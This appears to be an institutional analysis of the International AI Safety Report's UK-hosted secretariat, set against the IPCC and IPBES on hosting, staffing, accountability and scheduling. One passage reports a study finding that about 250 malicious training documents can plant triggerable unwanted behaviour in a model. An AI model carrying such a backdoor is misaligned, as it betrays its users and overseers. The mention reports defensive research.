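Observers gave different reasons for the choice of Bonn. The British Ecological Society's *Deliberations continue at the second IPBES plenary session* reported that delegates interviewed at the meeting had stressed that the host should be rich in biodiversity and committed to protecting it. The Society for Conservation Biology attributed Germany's success to money. Germany had pledged several million dollars for IPBES and another $6.5 million for related capacity building. Bonn also had nearly twenty other international bodies with relevant expertise, which the German delegate, Elsa Nickel,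 had cited in her pitch.

The Society's explanation fits the result better, since India and Kenya have far more biodiversity than Germany and neither reached the final round. But the ballot was secret, and delegations may have had several reasons for their votes. If money did decide it, a wealthy government bought some prestige and proximity by hosting, and governments commonly want a secretariat for those benefits.

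Germany nevertheless had to win a vote in Panama against four competitors, including South Korea, which lost narrowly. At the first IPBES plenary in January 2013, Ursula Heinen-Esser, a state secretary at the German environment ministry, thanked members for their trust in choosing Bonn, according to the IPBES session report. The UK never had to win such a vote, so a government unhappy with the UK's role in the AI Report can reasonably complain that nobody offered it an alternative.

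### Whom the IPBES secretariat answers to

The vote for Bonn decided which country would host the IPBES secretariat, but not which organisation would employ its staff. Governments had already invited UNEP, UNESCO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme to propose together how they might host a single secretariat, with the advantages, disadvantages and likely costs of each option. The terms of this invitation appear in a paper that IPBES prepared for its first plenary.

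In January 2013 the IPBES plenary chose UNEP to provide the secretariat. UNEP's Governing Council authorised this later that year, "within available resources", and UNEP has employed the staff since. The IISD reported that the plenary later approved an arrangement that made the other three organisations partners with an institutional link to IPBES.

The plenary made its request on the condition that the secretariat would be "solely accountable" to the plenary "on policy and programmatic matters", while UNEP would make the administrative arrangements. The plenary also asked UNEP to finalise an agreement with Germany on the secretariat's presence in Bonn. Such agreements usually cover matters such as premises and the legal status of staff, and do not give the host country a right to direct the work.

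Suppose the IPBES plenary orders an assessment of invasive species, but a German ministry would prefer a different subject. The ministry can argue its case in the plenary, where Germany is one member among many, but it cannot instruct the secretariat staff in Bonn. UNEP cannot tell them to drop the subject either, because the choice of assessments is a programme matter. However, if the assessment needs another staff member, UNEP's recruitment procedures apply, and slow recruitment could delay the work.

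IPBES has a partial remedy for this. Its Bureau, a small committee of the plenary, monitors the secretariat's performance between sessions and reviews how it manages resources, according to IPBES's *Bureau*. The Bureau could therefore notice that a post had been empty for six months and raise it with UNEP, but it would still depend on UNEP to fill the post.

The accountability rule resembles the one that the IPCC's plenary had failed to obtain seven months earlier, in June 2012. UNEP probably accepted for IPBES what it had resisted for the IPCC because the two bodies had different origins. WMO and UNEP had created the IPCC, so the 2012 draft would have taken away powers they already held. States created IPBES and then asked UNEP for help, so UNEP had no existing powers to lose.

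A host may claim some of the credit even when the rule is clear. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of his speech at the IPCC's June 2012 session, UNEP's representative, Jan Dusik, mentioned the establishment of IPBES among "various initiatives by UNEP". Governments had declared IPBES independent less than two months earlier. The Institute made a similar slip with the interim version of the AI Report.

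### The AI Report beside the two UN-hosted bodies

The table compares the arrangements. Entries that begin with "probably" are inferences from who created the secretariat or employs its staff.

| | IPCC | IPBES | The AI Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of the secretariat | 1989 memorandum between WMO and UNEP | 2012 resolution of 94 governments and the plenary's 2013 request to UNEP | UK policy paper of 2023 and procedures of 2024 |
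| Country of the seat | Switzerland | Germany | UK, with a smaller group at Mila in Canada |
| Employer | WMO for most staff; UNEP fills the deputy's post | UNEP | UK government for the Institute's staff; probably Mila for its own |
| Who instructs | Plenary and its committees assign tasks; the Secretary is accountable to the heads of WMO and UNEP | Plenary on policy and programme; UNEP on administration | Staff advise the Chair, but no rule settles whose instructions prevail |
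| Who appoints the head | WMO and UNEP, with input from the IPCC Chair | Probably UNEP, as the employer | No published rule |
| Who can end the arrangement | Probably WMO and UNEP together; otherwise it lasts as long as the IPCC | Probably either the plenary or UNEP | In practice the UK, which has promised to continue until the countries agree on a long-term home |

UN hosting spreads control of a secretariat among many governments, which limits what any one of them can do alone. States govern WMO and UNEP and make up the IPCC and IPBES plenaries. A British minister who wanted fewer people working on the AI Report could ask her own department to move them. A German minister who wanted the same for IPBES would have to persuade UNEP, which employs the staff, or the plenary, where other governments would learn of the request and could oppose it.

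For example, Saudi Arabia, one of the world's largest oil exporters, and the UK, which has long favoured cuts in emissions, jointly led the group that drafted the IPCC's 2011 reform proposals. Neither could have reshaped the secretariat to suit its climate policy without the other noticing. Shared control also makes improvements difficult. Proposals for a stronger head of secretariat and clearer accountability needed approval from the member governments and then from WMO and UNEP, and little of them was adopted.

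Individual governments keep other kinds of influence. Germany's pledges probably helped it win the IPBES seat, and Biermann's figures show that a few countries provide most of the IPCC's and IPBES's income. Much of the work on IPCC reports also takes place outside the Geneva secretariat, in technical support units that member governments arrange themselves. According to UNEP and WMO, these units have no institutional link to either organisation.

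UN organisations can also have a stake in the findings. UNEP promotes environmental protection, so its work looks more important when an assessment finds that species are disappearing faster than expected. Similarly, evidence of serious AI risks strengthens the case for the Institute, which studies them. But a UN host has no national AI industry to promote and no national election to consider.

A clear advantage of the UK arrangement is speed. The IPBES plenary asked UNEP for a secretariat more than two and a half years after the Busan agreement, whereas Bengio published the interim version of the AI Report about six months after Bletchley. AI changes quickly, which is some reason to prefer the faster method, at least for a first edition. The argument is weaker for later editions, because an established secretariat can keep working while governments negotiate over its future.

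The AI Report's lack of a plenary may matter more than the nationality of its host. When WMO's travel rules caused trouble, the IPCC's member governments discussed the problem together and sent WMO a joint complaint. The 2024 rules give the AI Report's Expert Advisory Panel no say over the secretariat's staff, budget or management. If several nominating countries thought the Institute was running the secretariat badly, each would have to raise it separately with the UK government.

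## Staffing: who employs the secretariat and who can withdraw it

The UK employs most of the AI Report's secretariat. An employer can instruct its staff and move them to other work. British civil servants and UN officials follow different rules about instructions, but neither set guarantees that the staff will stay. In February 2025, the US government ended its support for a team of about ten people helping the IPCC prepare its next assessment.

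### What civil servants and UN staff owe their employers

The Institute is part of DSIT, so its staff in the secretariat are presumably civil servants, who work under the Civil Service Code. The Code has its legal basis in a 2010 Act of Parliament and sets out four values: integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Under it, civil servants help the government of the day develop and carry out its policies, and they answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

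The Code gives the Report some protection. It requires objectivity, which means civil servants must base advice on evidence and must not ignore inconvenient facts. Suppose a manager at the Institute told a member of the secretariat to leave a critical comment out of the summary for the writers. The staff member could refuse because the summary would mislead the writers, report the request inside the department and, if necessary, complain to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers.

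However, the Code is mainly about how officials serve their own ministers. Political impartiality means serving governments of different parties equally well, not treating the UK's interests and Kenya's alike. A civil servant who helps a minister attract AI companies to Britain is doing her job. Once ministers have decided on a policy, civil servants also may not frustrate it by declining to act. If ministers moved four of the secretariat's staff to prepare for a summit, they would have to go, even if Bengio needed them to finish a chapter.

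At present, the staff's loyalty to ministers rarely conflicts with their loyalty to the Report. The UK government agreed to the writers' independence, so a civil servant who protects it is also carrying out government policy. But ministers can change that policy, and the staff would then have to follow the new one.

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states undertake not to try to influence them. The article covers the IPBES secretariat, whose staff work for UNEP and therefore for the UN. WMO, which employs most of the IPCC's Geneva staff, is a separate agency with a similar rule in its own convention.

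A government official who asks a member of the IPBES secretariat in Bonn to delay sending a draft chapter to reviewers breaks his government's undertaking, and she would break the Charter by following his instruction. At the Institute in London, the same request from a staff member's director could be ordinary management.

Despite Article 100, governments can still exert influence by withholding contributions or lobbying for one of their nationals to get a senior post. The article also does not address the UN's own interests, such as UNEP's interest in findings that make environmental protection look urgent. The Charter sets no penalty for a government that tries to influence staff.

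Secondments make the rule harder to uphold. A government may lend an official to a UN secretariat for a fixed period, after which he returns to a ministry that decides his next job. Article 100 applies to him while he works for the UN, but he may hesitate to annoy people who will soon be his managers again.

A Cold War case shows how much a seconded official can depend on his government. Vladimir Yakimetz, seconded to the UN by the Soviet Union, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN did not renew his contract when it expired that December. A UN tribunal rejected his complaint, partly because of the terms of his secondment, and the International Court of Justice let the ruling stand in 1987.

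UN members have also argued about staff whom governments lend at their own expense. By the mid-1990s, hundreds of them were working for the UN, many from wealthy countries. Developing countries objected, and in 1997 the General Assembly limited the practice to exceptional cases. The Institute's staff in the AI Report's secretariat are in a similar position, since one wealthy government pays them to work on a project for many governments. They are less independent in one respect, because their own department still manages them, whereas officials on loan to the UN take instructions from UN managers.

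### Two employers

The AI Report's secretariat has staff at both the Institute and Mila in Montreal. Bengio listed 13 people in November 2025. Bengio and colleagues listed the same 13 in February 2026, plus Lambrini Das, who had joined the Institute's group, making nine there and five at Mila. The host therefore does not seem to have removed anyone during the final months of work on a full edition.

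A second employer limits what the UK can do. DSIT cannot reassign or dismiss the people at Mila, and the Civil Service Code does not require them to serve British ministers. If a manager in London wanted a summary of comments to favour the Institute, colleagues in Montreal might notice and could tell Bengio. If the UK withdrew all its staff, five people who know the project would remain.

Mila is not a neutral employer either, because it is the Chair's institute. The 2026 edition lists Mila as an affiliation for Bengio, for core writer Shalaleh Rismani, and for Sören Mindermann, who was Bengio's scientific adviser during the planning phase. The staff at Mila are therefore well placed to protect the Chair from pressure by the host, but they offer less reassurance to a panel member who thinks the Chair has misjudged the evidence.

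The lists of names do not give job titles, hours or tasks, which an outsider would need to judge the balance between the two groups. Names are in alphabetical order within each group, so the lists do not show who heads the secretariat. The nine people at the Institute might each spend one day a week on the Report while the five at Mila work on it full time, or the reverse.

It also matters who pays the Mila staff, which the lists do not show. If Mila pays them from its own funds or from Canadian grants, they could continue without the UK. If the UK government pays them through a contract with Mila, it could end both groups' work at once.

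Some help comes from outside the secretariat. Mindermann and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center advised Bengio from February to July 2025 and then became consultants to the Report team. Two other people helped with citations and copyediting. The published acknowledgements do not show who engaged or paid any of them. Enquiries about the Report go to a DSIT address, so at least some of its correspondence is probably on the department's systems. The staff at Mila might need the department's cooperation to recover that correspondence if the UK left.

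### The Institute's research and the Chair's advisory role

Even conscientious staff may find it hard to be neutral about their employer's research, which covers many of the same risks as the Report. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that testing was central to the early government institutes in the UK, the United States and Japan. It listed building scientific consensus among the institutes' activities, and hosting the Report's secretariat fits that description. It also reported a criticism that close relations with industry, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

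Bengio included research from the Institute among the highlights of the November 2025 key update. The study, published the month before with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can let attackers trigger unwanted behaviour. The result was new and suggested that tampering with a model could take few resources, so the writers had good reasons to feature it. However, the main text describes it only as "recent research", and readers have to look up the reference to learn that the host was involved.

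An asterisk marks references that come mainly from AI companies, which helps readers who want to treat the companies' claims about their own products with caution. The host Institute's research has no equivalent mark, so readers can't identify it as easily.

The number of times the Report cites the Institute would be weak evidence of bias, because the Institute can test leading models before their release, which few other organisations can do, and a review that omitted its results would be less useful. A better test would be whether the writers criticise the Institute's weaker studies as readily as other people's. The Institute also publishes its own *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If its findings on how fast a capability was improving differed from the Report's, the secretariat's British staff would be handling a passage that contradicted their employer.

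Bengio and colleagues name 33 writers in the 2026 edition, and none gives the Institute as an employer. One, Nicole Wheeler, works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that DSIT sponsors. The Institute also offers more than £15 million in research funding. The list gives affiliations but not grants, so a writer at a university could receive some of this money without the list showing it.

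The Chair, Bengio, has a closer connection to the AI Security Institute, whose website names him as a member of its advisory board. The Institute studies the risks of advanced AI and may simply want his advice, since few scientists know as much about the subject. The role could also help the Report, since Bengio can speak directly to the Institute's leaders if the secretariat is short of staff.

But Bengio is also the main safeguard against the host's influence on the text, and he advises the organisation whose staff prepare the summaries and shortlists he may have to reject. The board's influence over the Institute and any payment to its members would affect how serious this overlap is. The contributor list in the 2026 edition gives his affiliations as the Université de Montréal, Mila and LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, but omits his seat on the Institute's board.

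The Institute has close links to the centre of the British government. Its website described Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and listed backing from the prime minister's office among its strengths. These links probably help the Institute get money and attention. They also mean that a dispute about the Report could quickly reach the prime minister's advisers.

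The 2024 rules do not provide for staff to step aside, and Bengio and colleagues do not describe a conflict-of-interest policy in the opening pages of the 2026 edition. Contributors may have declared interests privately, but that would not help outsiders judge the overlaps.

The IPCC's public conflict-of-interest policy covers authors, elected leaders and the professional staff of technical support units, the small teams that help the scientists in charge of each report. Staff in the Geneva secretariat follow the ethics rules of WMO or UNEP instead. A committee that includes lawyers from both organisations considers difficult cases. The IPCC therefore decided that people who provide administrative and scientific support can have conflicts that matter, even when they do not write the assessment.

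### National hosts inside the IPCC

Technical support units are the part of the IPCC that most resembles the UK's arrangement. The IPCC divides its main assessment among three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Two co-chairs lead each group with the help of a technical support unit. One of them comes from a developing country and the other from a developed one.

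The units do much of the same work as the AI Report's secretariat. They organise authors' meetings, prepare graphics, edit drafts and run websites. They also help choose authors. In April 2025 the unit for Working Group III, which covers ways to limit climate change, compiled 1,211 nominations in four days and sorted the candidates by expertise. The group's elected scientists then ranked the candidates and selected the authors.

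By custom, the co-chair from the developed country is expected to bring support for the unit. Governments therefore pay for these units directly or place them in national institutions. The IPCC (2025) thanked 12 governments for supporting its units, including those of China, France, Japan and the United States. In contrast, WMO and UNEP provide the two senior posts in the Geneva secretariat.

Because the units are not part of WMO or UNEP, working on an assessment does not make their staff UN officials. Article 100 would therefore not protect an employee of a national research programme whose government told her to stop that work. Although the IPCC has UN staff at its centre, people with national employers do much of the work closest to the text.

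National hosting has practical advantages. A unit in the co-chair's own country can work with her every day, and a government may pay for experts whom the IPCC's central budget could not cover. Spreading the units among several countries also limits each host's influence, because the host of one unit has no control over the other working groups. All member governments must still approve the summaries for policymakers.

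### The US withdrawal

In July 2023 the IPCC's member governments elected Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist, as co-chair of Working Group III alongside Joy Jacqueline Pereira, who was based in Malaysia. The US government supported most of their unit. The Biden administration had committed roughly $1.5 million to it, according to the February 2025 press report *NASA cuts off international climate science support*.

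In January 2025, the group's co-chairs described the unit in one of the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025). Five people worked in Washington at the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research. A team in Asheville, North Carolina, was on call for editing, graphics and web work. A smaller office at a university in Kuala Lumpur had an administrator and temporary staff, with money from the United States, Norway and New Zealand. The co-chairs were looking for a senior scientist to work there.

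The Trump administration stopped the American work within a month of taking office on 20 January. Keating, McSweeney and Tandon (2025) collected American press accounts in *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. The Washington Post reported that the unit's ten staff still had jobs but had been unable to do any IPCC work since 14 February. According to other reports, NASA managed the Global Change Research Program's contracts, and NASA's leaders, rather than the programme's, had ended the unit's contract. A NASA spokesperson said the agency was following guidance to eliminate "non-essential consulting contracts".

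The number of people affected is slightly uncertain. Merner (2025), in *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*, counted nine Americans among the ten staff. The co-chairs had reported only five in Washington, so the ten probably also include specialists in Asheville and the administrator in Kuala Lumpur. By either count, the working group lost most of its professional support.

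The news became public on 20 February, four days before the IPCC's plenary was due to open in Hangzhou, China. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the government had refused to let the State Department's delegation travel and that NASA had ended the unit's contract. Calvin could not go either, so her fellow scientists and the member governments had to discuss the outline of her group's report without her.

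Calvin's absence exposed a weakness in the IPCC's arrangements that had little to do with the unit. The plenary had elected her, but NASA paid her salary, and the US government could keep her from attending the plenary's meetings. NASA later abolished the post of chief scientist, and she lost her job there. She remained co-chair, an elected position from which the US government could not remove her. According to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*, the IPCC's Chair, Jim Skea, saw "no route to her leaving that role".

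The immediate effect on the plenary was small, although it was the first the United States had missed since the IPCC was founded in 1988. Skea told Keating and colleagues that about 60 member countries were absent from every meeting and that nobody in the room mentioned the American absence. Governments agreed on the outlines of all three working group reports. But Skea also said that the IPCC had received no formal communication from the United States, and that nothing comparable had happened to a support unit before.

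### How the working group recovered

Other governments and institutions gradually replaced part of the lost support. The table is based on the co-chairs' reports of January and October 2025 and March 2026.

| Location | January 2025 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Five staff | Contract ended in February 2025 |
| Asheville | Specialists on call | No further contribution reported |
| Kuala Lumpur | An administrator and temporary staff | A senior scientist joined in October 2025 |
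| Germany | No staff | A head of science joined in May 2025 |
| Luxembourg | No staff | Two posts created in August 2025, still vacant in March 2026 |
| Singapore | No staff for this group | Another working group's support staff began helping with IT |

The first replacement took about three months to arrive, and the two posts in Luxembourg were still vacant after more than a year. In the October edition of the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025), the co-chairs thanked seven governments for supporting the unit. By March 2026 they were thanking nine, having added Ireland and Singapore. Both lists include the United States, apparently for its earlier help.

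The work continued while the unit was short-staffed. The group finished choosing 222 authors and review editors in early July 2025, close to the 226 in the previous assessment. They first met in Paris that December, at a joint meeting that Working Group I took the lead in organising. The co-chairs reported in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) that every chapter team had delivered its first internal draft on time.

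This was a better result than some observers had expected. Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* predicted that losing the unit would delay the working group. The IPCC's overall timetable was still unsettled in October 2026, but governments had disagreed about it since 2024, before the US withdrew its staff. Reuters's *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reported that governments disagreed over how much time the authors and reviewers needed and whether the assessment should be ready for the UN's 2028 climate talks.

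The co-chairs' reports do not fully measure the damage. The co-chairs are describing their own performance to the governments that elected them, so they have reason to emphasise progress. Chapters written by volunteers can also arrive on time even if the remaining staff worked many extra hours or dropped other tasks. The group lost its staff before it had chosen its authors. Losing staff while thousands of review comments were arriving would probably have done more harm.

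The United States did not nominate any authors for the new assessment, but other organisations nominated Americans. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) counted 55 authors at US institutions across the three working groups. Universities and philanthropists raised money for travel that the government would previously have covered. Most authors, unlike the support staff, had other employers and did not depend on NASA's contract, which limited the damage.

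On 7 January 2026, President Trump announced in a memorandum to government departments that the United States would withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and IPBES (The White House, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). According to Carbon Brief, the IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving. A member can stop attending, nominating authors and paying, which the United States had already done in 2025.

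The announcement changed little for the support unit because the contract had ended eleven months earlier and replacements were already at work. Losing American money is a slower and possibly larger problem for the IPCC as a whole. Carbon Brief calculated that the United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988, or roughly $67 million. The IPCC's most recent figures at the time showed no American contribution for 2025.

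The shortage of money may also reduce the number of staff. Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya*, a Turkish newspaper column based on other news reports, described possible savings on recruitment, staff travel, editing and translation. Skea had warned the March 2026 plenary that the assessment would be at risk unless contributions rose considerably. Total contributions from governments had also fallen in 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, so the United States was not the only cause. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) reported that the plenary that October was suspended without agreement on a budget.

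### Could the same happen to the AI Report?

The UK could withdraw its staff from the AI Report as easily as NASA ended its contract. NASA did not need a plenary vote or permission from WMO and UNEP, and DSIT would not need permission from the nominating countries. The UK has promised to keep hosting the secretariat until the countries agree on another home, but it made that promise on a web page and in a press release, with no known treaty or contract behind it.

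A British withdrawal might also be much less visible. NASA's decision attracted attention because it came just before a plenary and affected a well-known scientist. The Institute could leave two posts vacant after resignations, then lend a third person to another team for six months. Each decision might have a sensible explanation, and the result would be visible only in the next edition's contributor list.

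NASA's explanation shows how hard it can be to establish a host's motive. The administration was hostile to international climate policy, but the agency presented the decision as a way to save money on consultants. Both motives may have played a part, and the assessment lost the same people either way. A British government that cut the secretariat during a general reduction in civil service jobs might have no wish to influence the Report.

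The UK is probably less likely to leave. Its government proposed the AI Report, still praises it, and gains some international prestige from hosting it. The nine staff cost the Institute little. President Trump, by contrast, had campaigned against climate agreements and had already withdrawn the US from the Paris Agreement once.

The UK also has less power over Bengio than the United States had over Calvin, so the AI Report is better protected in this respect than Working Group III was. Bengio works in Canada for organisations that the British government does not control, so DSIT could not order him to miss a meeting. He could continue to lead the writers as Chair if the Institute's staff left.

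The AI Report is more exposed than Working Group III in other respects. Working Group III could turn to the other working groups, the Geneva secretariat and governments that already met regularly in the plenary. The AI Report has one secretariat, which depends mainly on the Institute, and its nominating countries have no regular meeting at which Germany could offer one post and Singapore another. A dozen people would be easier to replace than the IPCC's largest contributor, and the countries could still arrange help by telephone, but somebody would first have to take charge of asking them.

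In the American case, US officials stopped participating and lost their say in the text. There is no evidence that they threatened to close the unit unless the scientists changed a passage, so the case does not show what happens when a host stays and uses its position to influence an assessment. A host that wanted to affect the AI Report would do better to stay. Bengio might then hesitate to get into a dispute with the Institute if he believed he could lose most of his secretariat, even if nobody there had mentioned the possibility.

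A withdrawal would also hurt the AI Report sooner because its full editions appear only about a year apart. Working Group III had years to finish its assessment, so it could wait three months for a head of science and eight months for a senior scientist. If the Institute withdrew its staff in October, before an edition due in February, the five people at Mila might have to organise the final review before replacements arrived.

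## Timing: who sets the calendar

International summits have set most of the AI Report's deadlines.

| Publication | Date planned in the 2024 rules | Release | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim version | Second quarter of 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full edition | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First key update | None | 15 October 2025 | None |
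| Second key update | None | 25 November 2025 | None |
| Second full edition | None | 3 February 2026 | India, February 2026 |

### Why the first full edition came late

The first full edition missed its planned quarter by about a month. No public document gives the reason, but the most likely one is the timing of the French summit. At Bletchley, the UK had announced that France would host the next in-person summit in late 2024, so the original plan probably assumed a summit in that quarter. France held it in February 2025 instead.

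The deadline for the final report was already shifting when the interim version came out. The UK government's press release for that version, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), said in its summary that the final report was due "by the end of 2024", but further down it said "in time for the AI Action Summit". Bengio later wrote on his website that he would present the report in France "next February".

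The work had also grown, since Bengio had invited companies and civil society groups to send evidence. The writers kept working until 5 December, and the report came out eight weeks later. If the summit had been in early November, the same gap would have required them to stop around the beginning of September. They may have needed the extra months or used them because France had made them available.

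If the summit was the reason, France moved the date and the UK followed. A host that ties an assessment to summits gives some control over timing to whichever government holds the next summit.

### How a host can affect the date

The 2024 rules give the Chair the final say over the text but do not specify who sets the Report's dates. The secretariat has to deliver the Report on time and is asked in paragraph 13 to explore options for reports after 2024. As Chair, Bengio could argue that his "ultimate responsibility" for a report includes its timing, but the rules give the secretariat a clearer role.

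The UK had its own reasons to publish before the Seoul summit, which it co-hosted with South Korea. The timing also helped the Report, because ministers are more likely to read an assessment when they are about to discuss its subject. Before the second full edition came out, Bengio said he hoped it would prompt conversations at the India summit, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

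A summit's date stays fixed even if a chapter is unfinished. If the Chair wants two more weeks to settle a dispute about evidence, he has to take them from a later stage of the work or publish too late for the summit audience. Staffing decisions can also reduce the time available for writing. Suppose the Institute moves two of its nine people to other work during the final review. Sorting the comments then takes a week longer, and the writers lose that week because the publication date is fixed.

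The ministry could also delay publication through its own procedures. The interim version and the first full edition each needed a minister's signature on the foreword and a slot with the government's press office. A minister who disliked a chapter on job losses could put off signing without ever asking for a change. There is no evidence that this has happened. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) announced the latest edition from Montreal, which suggests that DSIT's press office now matters less, although the announcement still quoted a British minister.

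### The election of May 2024

British elections can also affect the calendar. The UK government (2024) published the interim version on Friday 17 May. The following Wednesday, the day Bengio gives for its delivery in Seoul, Rishi Sunak called a general election for 4 July. The Government Communication Service told civil servants in its *General Election guidance* (2024) that restrictions would begin on Saturday 25 May. An eight-day delay would have pushed publication into the restricted period.

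Nobody running the Report could have planned for the election rules. The government published them on 23 May, two days before they took effect, according to *Library deposit of General Election Guidance for UK Civil Servants*, a minister's letter to the House of Commons Library (Glen, 2024). There is also no sign that anyone hurried the interim version out because of the election. In February the government had announced that it would be published in the second quarter, and the Seoul summit explains the choice of week.

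The Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) applied to all UK civil servants, which would include the Institute's staff in the secretariat but not Bengio or the staff at Mila. Its general aim was to stop departments from competing with candidates for public attention or appearing to take sides. Routine business could continue, so the secretariat could still have arranged meetings and collated comments, but publishing was harder.

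Some of the guidance would have supported publication. International business was to "continue as normal", and ministers could attend summits. Departments could also issue routine press notices about independent committees' reports that the departments were required to publish, but no known law required DSIT to publish the AI Report.

The rules on research were less helpful. A department that had announced a statistical release for a general period, without naming the day, was not supposed to publish it during the election. The same applied to social research, and similar principles covered other government analysis. The government had announced the interim version only for the second quarter of 2024. Officials might have argued that a review by independent scientists was neither social research nor government analysis, but the rule on unnamed dates was probably the closest one they had.

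We can only infer what would have happened if the text had been ready on 28 May. DSIT would probably have shared it privately with other governments as international business and held back the public release until after the 4 July election. Labour won, so new ministers would then have needed a briefing and probably a new foreword. DSIT would likely have published the text in the second half of July, about two months after the Seoul summit.

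The delay could also have affected the next edition. Departments could not normally launch public consultations during the election period. If officials had treated Bengio's invitation to companies and civil society as a consultation, those groups would have had less time to send evidence.

Such a delay could have happened without anyone objecting to the Report's findings. The restrictions serve a good purpose in Britain, where they protect voters from a civil service that takes sides. But the other countries on the Expert Advisory Panel would still have received the Report late because of an election in which they had no part.

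### How the IPCC sets its dates

In the IPCC, governments set the schedule together in plenary, and the secretariat's hosts, WMO and UNEP, do not decide it. Under the procedures for preparing reports, which the IPCC (2013) amended, the plenary agrees on each report's scope, outline and work plan, including the schedule and budget. The scientists who co-chair a working group then carry out the plan.

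A host cannot choose a date that suits it, but the plenary works by consensus, so a few governments can block any date. They have done so for the three working group reports of the seventh assessment, which authors are already writing. Since 2024, governments have failed to agree on delivery dates at six in-person sessions in a row.

The dispute is mainly about the "global stocktake", a review under the Paris Agreement of countries' collective progress against climate change. The second stocktake ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. At the October 2026 plenary in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven possible timetables to the four listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

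| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Limiting climate change | All before the late-2028 summit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Yes |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | No |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | No |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Yes |

Even the fastest of these options would only partly serve the stocktake, because just one report, on physical science, would be out when the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

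Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five other countries supported publishing the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Bomzan reported that India was concerned about whether scientists from developing countries could take part properly, while Saudi Arabia objected to overlapping reviews and the burden on governments with few staff. Kenya also wanted the timetable to protect developing countries' participation. Its IPCC representative, Joyce Kimutai, said in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive".

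Ministers from 35 countries, mostly European and small-island states, suspected other motives. In a letter, they criticised "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases", according to an AFP report in ETV Bharat, *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Russia are large exporters of fossil fuels, so they could benefit if governments reviewed their targets without the new reports.

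The argument about participation is still serious, because many authors work unpaid and some struggle to get time away from their jobs. But the group of least developed countries, which the longer timetable should help, complained about the delay. Zambia suggested that the IPCC could meet the 2028 deadline and protect participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving more support.

Jim Skea, the IPCC's Chair, suspended the October session without deciding the timetable or the budget. Governments met again online and on 4 December agreed on a budget for 2027, but put off the timetable decision until a plenary in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea called the discussions encouraging. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said that work could continue only "under very difficult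 conditions".

The postponement probably favours the countries that want later dates. In April, Skea had told Carbon Brief that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the two options that meet the 2028 deadline are no longer realistic. But he may have left some margin, and the authors have kept working in the meantime. Still, a government that preferred 2029 only had to keep withholding its agreement, without needing to persuade the others.

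WMO and UNEP do not appear to have taken sides in this dispute. The secretariat's interim head, Ko Barrett, submitted a paper on the options on Skea's behalf. India complained that labelling the options with their supporters' names was unfair to governments that agreed with only parts of an option, and Saudi Arabia questioned the paper's accuracy. Both could raise these objections in front of the other member governments. A country that disliked the timetable for the AI Report could raise it at a panel meeting, but the panel has no power to change the date.

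### Speed and time for review

The IPCC's procedures also set minimum review periods. Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and at least six unless the plenary decides otherwise. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks for the second draft, and governments have at least eight more for the summary for policymakers. The three reviews therefore take at least 22 weeks in total, not counting the time authors need to revise. The co-chairs should also try to keep government reviews from overlapping with each other or with UN climate talks.

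The AI Report's 2024 rules set no minimum, and no public record shows how many days panel members had. The UK government announced the panel's members on 1 February 2024 and published the interim version 15 weeks later, so members had at most 15 weeks, seven fewer than the IPCC's minimum.

A shorter review is reasonable for a shorter text. The second full edition of the AI Report has about 220 pages, whereas an IPCC assessment has thousands, and governments must approve its summaries line by line. AI research also becomes outdated quickly. The IPCC chose authors for its seventh assessment in August 2025, and no report would come out before April 2028 under any of the four options. A review of AI systems that took this long would mostly describe models that companies had already replaced.

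The two key updates are the best evidence that the present arrangement can move fast. They argued that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", and they came out 41 days apart, with no summit deadline to meet. The next full edition followed ten weeks after the second update. The AI Report produced five publications in less than 21 months, while the IPCC's member governments have spent nearly three years without agreeing on dates for their reports.

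The UK sped up the work by supplying staff without waiting for other governments to agree, but much of the speed comes from the Chair's power to approve the text himself. A UN host could probably work almost as fast under the same rule, and the UK would be much slower if 30 governments had to approve every line of a summary.

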